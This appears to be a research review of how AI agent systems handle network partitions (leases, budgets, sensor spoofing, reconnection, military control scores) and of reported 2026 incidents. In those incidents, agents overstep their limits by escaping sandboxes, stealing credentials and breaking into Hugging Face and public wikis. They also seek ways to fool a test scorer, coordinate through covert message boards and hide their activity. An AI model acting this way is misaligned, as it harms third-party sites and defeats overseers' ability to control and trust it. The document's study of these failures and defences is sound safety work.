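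Deochake also tested numbered heartbeats for places without reliable clocks. The service accepts a heartbeat only if its number is one to three higher than that of the last one it received. This seems to limit how many leftover heartbeats a worker can use, but the worker could still save one for later. EHV doesn't use clock times to decide which policy update is newer, so an attacker cannot backdate one, but it still needs a timer to measure 60 seconds.

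### Dividing a budget among sites

A lease limits how long an agent can act, but not how much it does in that time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. It calls revocation largely unsolved when agents can pass on permissions while offline.

A limit on the total is harder to enforce when several sites share it. Suppose four sites may spend 100 between them. If each site checks its own copy of the shared total, a partition could let each spend the full 100, or 400 altogether. The control plane can prevent this by dividing the budget beforehand:

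```
25 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 100
```

Each site can then spend its 25 without contacting the others, and the total cannot exceed 100 even during a partition. *Complete CALM* (2026), a theoretical paper on coordination, gives the general principle that commitments can remain available during a partition if each one is made by a single participant.

The agents at one site still share its 25. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reserving part of a shared quantity before each purchase, much as He and Yu propose for spare servers.

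The drawback is that a site that needs 40 has to stop at 25, even if the other sites have spent nothing. Sites can transfer money while they are connected, but the sender should deduct it before the receiver adds it, so that a lost message can leave money unused but can't create any. Some limits can't be divided. If there is only one spare server, for example, only one site can hold the permission to stop a server.

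### Stolen devices and keys held in hardware

A thief can keep a stolen device offline so that an order to erase it never arrives. Leases and budgets still help if the services the agent uses enforce them. Limits that exist only on the device are weaker, because the thief may be able to alter them or set the clock back.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes using keys that never leave the hardware instead of secrets that software can copy. Each service would have its own key, and a person would sign a statement of what the agent may do. Meyer and Larmanjat also suggest that a security chip check the operating system and the agent's software before the device starts. These measures make it harder to copy an agent's identity or alter its software, but they don't show who is holding the device. A thief might be able to use the key without extracting it.

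The damage also depends on whose key the attacker has. When Deochake copied a worker's key and its latest heartbeat, the copy worked alongside the real worker but lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. An attacker with the parent's signing key could produce new heartbeats indefinitely, and a disconnected service would accept them. The only remedy is to send every service a new public key over the network.

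Deochake therefore assumes that secure hardware protects the parent's key, and excludes physical attacks on that hardware. But an attacker who steals a device can attempt such attacks. Secure hardware can also have flaws. Sharma cites StackWarp, a 2026 vulnerability in AMD processors that can break the protection EHV relies on. Fixing it requires a firmware update, which a device offline for months may not have received.

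### Missing and falsified sensor data

Losing a connection can also deprive agents of information. Meyer and Larmanjat recommend that an agent recognise when a sensor has stopped reporting instead of inventing the missing readings.

How software represents missing messages can greatly affect agents' safety and performance. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) simulated three drones exploring an area while their links sometimes failed. Drones that predicted the missing messages covered 91.0% of the area, close to the result with full communication. When the software filled the gaps with zeros instead, coverage fell to 83.4% and the average number of collisions rose from 8.7 to 31.9. The drones could not distinguish a zero that meant "no message" from a real report.

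Predictions are most likely to be wrong if an attacker changes something while communication is down. A system could label them as estimates and stop using them for dangerous decisions after a set time.

False readings are harder to handle because nothing appears to be missing. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that generative models can produce readings plausible enough to pass ordinary anomaly checks. There may also be no time for a better check. A relay that protects a power grid can work on a four-millisecond cycle, while one method of authenticating a recording needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. An operator could use that method to verify a spoken command, but it is too slow for deciding whether the relay should cut the power.

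Hatami and colleagues conclude that detectors should not make the final decision in safety-critical systems, and recommend also using provenance and physical evidence. A signed temperature reading proves which thermometer produced it, but someone could have heated the thermometer. Pressure and fuel-use readings from separate sensors would make this deception harder. A network partition can cut an agent off from those other readings, which may make the agent easier to deceive.

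### Reconnecting safely

When a connection returns, the control plane has little information about what the agent did while disconnected. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message, because a failed agent may not report its own failure. The server restores the agent's status as soon as the agent sends anything. Restoring its status should not also restore its permissions, since the agent may have kept working while disconnected under rules that have since changed.

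In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, the root agent rejects any command that a returning agent bases on an expired lease or an outdated state of the home. The returning agent must then load the current state and request a new lease. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an approval is valid only for the policy state it was based on. A request that waited in a queue during a partition may therefore need a new decision even if its lease has not expired.

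When a partition ends, the two sides may not recognise each other's signatures at first. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) describes this happening when an authority changes its signing key during the partition and only one side receives the new key. It recommends accepting any key that is within its validity period and not revoked. However, a side that missed the new key may also have missed revocations, so it should update its list of revoked keys before accepting signatures from the other side.

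If an agent loses contact during a task, HearthNet may give the task to another agent. That is fine for switching on a lamp, but a payment could go out twice if the first agent completed it just before losing contact. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the outcome as unknown in such cases, as KedgeFlow does.

Actions on the two sides can also conflict even if each was reasonable. If both sides sold the last item in stock, for example, the company has to cancel one sale and compensate the customer.

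Shared memory needs similar care. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that simultaneous changes to shared memory can combine into a state that no agent intended. In the office system, an agent on one side of a partition might record a customer's new address while an employee on the other side marks that customer's recent requests as fraudulent. If software merged the two records, the result would contain both the fraud warning and the fraudster's address, and the office could send the customer's next statement to the fraudster.

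Memory entries written during the partition therefore need the same quarantine as memories that come from outside text. If the control plane revoked an agent's access during the partition, any work the agent did after that also needs review. This includes results that have already reached people, according to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026).

### Military proposals

Military systems have to work where an enemy is actively trying to cut their links. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring how much control people still have over a team of agents. The Control Quality Score combines six values between 0 and 1:

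- how closely the agents' reading of instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much corrections change the agents' behaviour
- how closely the agents' beliefs match the operator's assessment
- how much of the budget for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the agents synchronised with the operator
- what share of the team is responding and behaving consistently

The score is the lowest of the six, so good results on five cannot hide a failure on the other. As it falls, software outside the agents' control tightens the limits:

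| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | The operator checks the agents more often |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Agents may take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents may only protect themselves, and each action needs explicit approval |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents follow a predefined safe behaviour |

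An agent that misses a scheduled synchronisation may also take only reversible actions until it has caught up.

Sahoo illustrates the system with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, false sensor data persuades three of them that a valuable target is nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, but one of them moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts the whole team. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs and flags the false source to the others, and the score rises to 0.86 by minute 45.

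The example's arithmetic is inconsistent. Sahoo divides the effect of a correction by a target, which is 0.6 for the disobedient drone but 1.0 at other points in the mission. With 1.0 throughout, the score would have fallen to 0.40, on the border of the level where every action needs approval. The thresholds therefore mean little until someone fixes the scales and tests them.

A jammer could also exploit the score. If an attacker silences four of the eight drones, the share that responds falls to 0.5, and the other four are limited to reversible actions. Silencing a fifth lowers the score to 0.375. Sahoo's recovery procedure would regroup the drones that still respond, but the limits could take effect before it finished.

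Dividing a budget for irreversible actions is meant to keep the team within its limit even if the drones lose contact with one another, but these budgets don't ensure that. Each drone may use 5.0 points and the whole team 25.0, yet eight drones using 5.0 each would use 40.0. They could exceed the team's limit before missing their next 15-minute synchronisation. Giving each drone 3.125 points would prevent this.

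Armed forces are already adopting agents for command and control, which means directing and coordinating forces. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine whether existing methods can support such promises in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

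A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. For instance, testers usually assume that a system behaves the same way each time, that its connections to other systems are fixed and that test results stay valid. But an agent that accumulates memory changes from one week to the next even if nobody updates it.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims may be possible as methods mature, such as that an agent will stay within a defined mission or that software will enforce a particular constraint. They derive ten such claims and recommend setting conditions for when test evidence expires. They leave whether people can supervise these systems to later research.

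A degraded mode makes testing harder. An agent that has switched to a smaller model and is working from old data is a different system from the one that passed its tests while connected. It would need its own tests, including tests of switching into and out of the degraded mode.

### Tests under jamming and partition

Few of these designs have faced a broken network, even in a laboratory:

| Design | Form of evidence | Disconnection in the test |
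|---|---|---|
| Deochake's heartbeats | Working code, partly with GPT-4o mini agents | Simulated packet loss and complete cut-off |
| Message prediction for drones | Simulation of three drones | Random link failures |
| *HearthNet* | Smart-home demonstration | An agent returning with an outdated state or lease |
| Faramesh | Test on one computer | Timeouts, but no partition |
| EHV | Computer check of a simplified model with one agent | A partition as one possible state of the model |
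| Google Cloud's degraded modes | Recommendations | None |
| Control Quality Score | Example worked out on paper | None |

The check of EHV covered all 324 states of its model and found no forbidden action, but Sharma has not tested the design on real hardware. No test in the table exposed a team of language-model agents to deliberate jamming.

Research on uncrewed vehicles has gone further. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, cites a study in which vehicles trained under simulated jamming had a 40% higher mission success rate than vehicles using traditional protocols. It also describes swarms that coordinate without sending messages, so jamming their links has no effect, but they coordinate less efficiently. These results on vehicle coordination don't show whether language-model agents would respect an expired lease or resist an injection after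 losing contact.

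## What incidents in real systems show

Agents also caused harm outside the laboratory in 2026. In the best-documented incidents, they did so without an outside attacker, while working on tasks that their developers or testers had set. The agents had more access than those people intended or realised.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, and OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox without direct internet access, but they could all reach a server that supplied software packages, and many shared one login to it.

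Agents had been using this server to communicate since May. OpenAI reports that on 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server, and late on 4 July their heavy traffic made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of its incident response understood the significance of the message board. The agents soon built a new one:

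```
8 July    agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server
          and start a new message board
10 July   an agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins online
          and posts them to the board
11 July   agents enter Hugging Face's production systems
13 July   Hugging Face cuts off their access
16 July   Hugging Face announces the break-in
20 July   OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it
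```

Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks.

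ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions at Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the automated scorer. The second explanation seems better, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible.

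The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the timing, saying that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its systems.

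Excessive authority made the break-in possible, because a server meant only to supply packages also let the agents reach the internet and one another. Messages between agents then spread the attack, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in. That rate can't be generalized to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because the few that found the board were usually ones with impossible tasks that had gone looking for a way to cheat.

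The agents also poisoned data by replacing a trusted software image in the package server's cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything loaded it. On 19 July, however, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used it to regain administrator control.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion by cutting off access, but the attack was already weakening because many agents had reached the end of their runs. The main coordinators had all finished by the morning of 12 July. OpenAI later stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and shut down the research model behind most of the attack.

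Of these incidents, the outage on 4 July comes closest to a cascade of load. Agents were sharing commands and results through the server, and their combined activity brought it down. But OpenAI does not trace how one agent's requests led to another's, so this may have been simple overuse. The outage also led the staff who restored the server to discover that agents had taken control of it.

### A message board on a German wiki

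Other OpenAI agents built a message board on a public website. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in September (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that the agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, beginning in May. Their task was to look up information on the web, which had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet, but they found a way around the block.

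collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts, which contained answers to the agents' tasks and ways around their restrictions. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents used 3,700 names over six weeks. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could have used several names or several could have shared one. The researchers who discovered the activity believe that these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. In both incidents, some agents tried to hide what they were doing.

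The incident harmed a volunteer site. Its moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup pages. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself, which an outside security expert called attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description.

It is less clear what stopped the activity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, notes that visits from OpenAI's network addresses came just before the posts stopped. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company shut the agents down.

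The wiki case shows that agents can gain a shared memory that their operator did not build and does not govern, a situation the laboratory studies of shared memory did not cover. Quarantine, expiry dates and rollback all depend on the operator controlling the store. On DseWiki, OpenAI could not set an expiry date or restore an earlier version, and restarting the agents would have left their posts in place for the next ones to read. The operator's understanding of how the agents were connected would also have been wrong, because agents that were supposed to work alone could exchange messages through the same pages.

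An outsider able to edit the wiki could have poisoned this memory too, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to find more ways to create their own communication systems as they become more capable. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that researchers soon found similar activity on at least 12 more websites. Reuters describes many of the sites as obscure, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008. Blocking known message boards would not be enough, because an operator would be unlikely to think of banning a site like that. The operator would instead have to specify where agents may write and block everything else, as the control planes described earlier do.

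### Single agents on real websites

Anthropic's incidents involved fewer agents and did less damage. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

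In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited several actions, such as making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions." The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

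Excessive authority was again the cause, and a gateway that blocked every submission not specifically permitted would have stopped the tip. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

Earlier incidents began with input closer to deception, although nobody meant to deceive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The false statement doesn't fully explain what happened, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that they were real. Each case involved a single agent that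 didn't try to coordinate with others, so these incidents provide no evidence about how failures spread between agents.

### Time to detection

The delays ranged from a day to about seven months, partly depending on whether detection means an alarm, a response or finding the agents responsible:

| Activity | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on OpenAI's package server | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 2 weeks |
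| Takeover of the server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, 27 June; staff took it offline on 5 July | 1 day to the alarm, 9 to the response |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July | 2 days for the victim, 9 for the operator |
| Posts on DseWiki | May | The site's moderator, by June; outside researchers, late August | Weeks for the site, about 3 months for the researchers |
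| Earliest of Anthropic's four cases | January | Anthropic, around August | About 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, before its October report | About 2 months, including reporting |

In June, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity within a day of the takeover, and responders connected it to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop, so a faster alarm would not have been enough. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment with hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if the team had acted on it.

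Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more automatic response for the company's own tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, and when it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay while people decide, but it works only if the classifier detects the attempt, and each false alarm ends a legitimate task.

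Even the starting date of an incident can change as investigators find more records. In a conference talk that Fortune (2026) covered in August, OpenAI staff traced the origins of the Hugging Face breach to 7 May. The company's later technical report lists a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April.

### Comparison with laboratory results

The incidents support the laboratory finding that one agent's output can redirect many others through a shared store, but they seem to contradict another finding. In the imitation of Moltbook, researchers could not get a message to spread through posts alone, yet the board on OpenAI's server drew hundreds of agents into an attack. This is probably because the experimental messages promoted a new goal, while the board offered agents help with the task they already had.

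The incidents provide little evidence about prompt injection, the subject of much of the laboratory work. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got a widely used coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed. The test used a real product, but it measured how often the attack worked for the researcher, not how many attackers try it or how many users they reach.

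The incidents are also a poor basis for predicting how often products will misbehave, because most of the serious ones happened in tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that using its products' instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. However, DseWiki shows that agents can get around restrictions even when the task is unrelated to hacking.

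### How often attacks happen in use

To calculate how often injections succeed in ordinary use, a company would need to know how many malicious texts its agents read and how many of those changed what an agent did. Published counts rarely include both. For example, Microsoft's count of attempts to influence assistants' memories doesn't show how many succeeded.

AI companies have published better figures on agents that misbehave without an attacker, but the rates vary enormously with the test:

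```
Anthropic's first review:      3 / 141,000 runs = 1 in 47,000
UK AI Security Institute test: 9 / 43 runs      = about 1 in 5
```

The second figure comes from a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unapproved actions that affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The first figure covers many evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and it includes only unauthorised access to outside systems, so comparing the two rates can't show that one model is more dangerous than another.

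Rates per output can also be misleading. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises monitoring by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. An agent may produce hundreds of outputs during one long task, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher.

### Why known incidents are a biased sample

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic's first review missed the January case because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. This makes other cases that serious less likely in those records, but the scans could have missed some. A company that kept no such records would have nothing to report,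 even if its agents had caused serious incidents.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known for weeks. The wiki posts were public, so outsiders could find them, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites after the first report. They could not have found messages on a company's private server in the same way. A successful injection at an ordinary business may be even harder to find, because the agent can still give a normal-looking answer and the business may have no reason to publish the case.

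Incident databases can introduce the opposite error by counting the same event more than once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the wiki incident to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023 as its start. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the Hugging Face attack. Counting these entries would give three incidents spread over several years, but there were only two, both in 2026.
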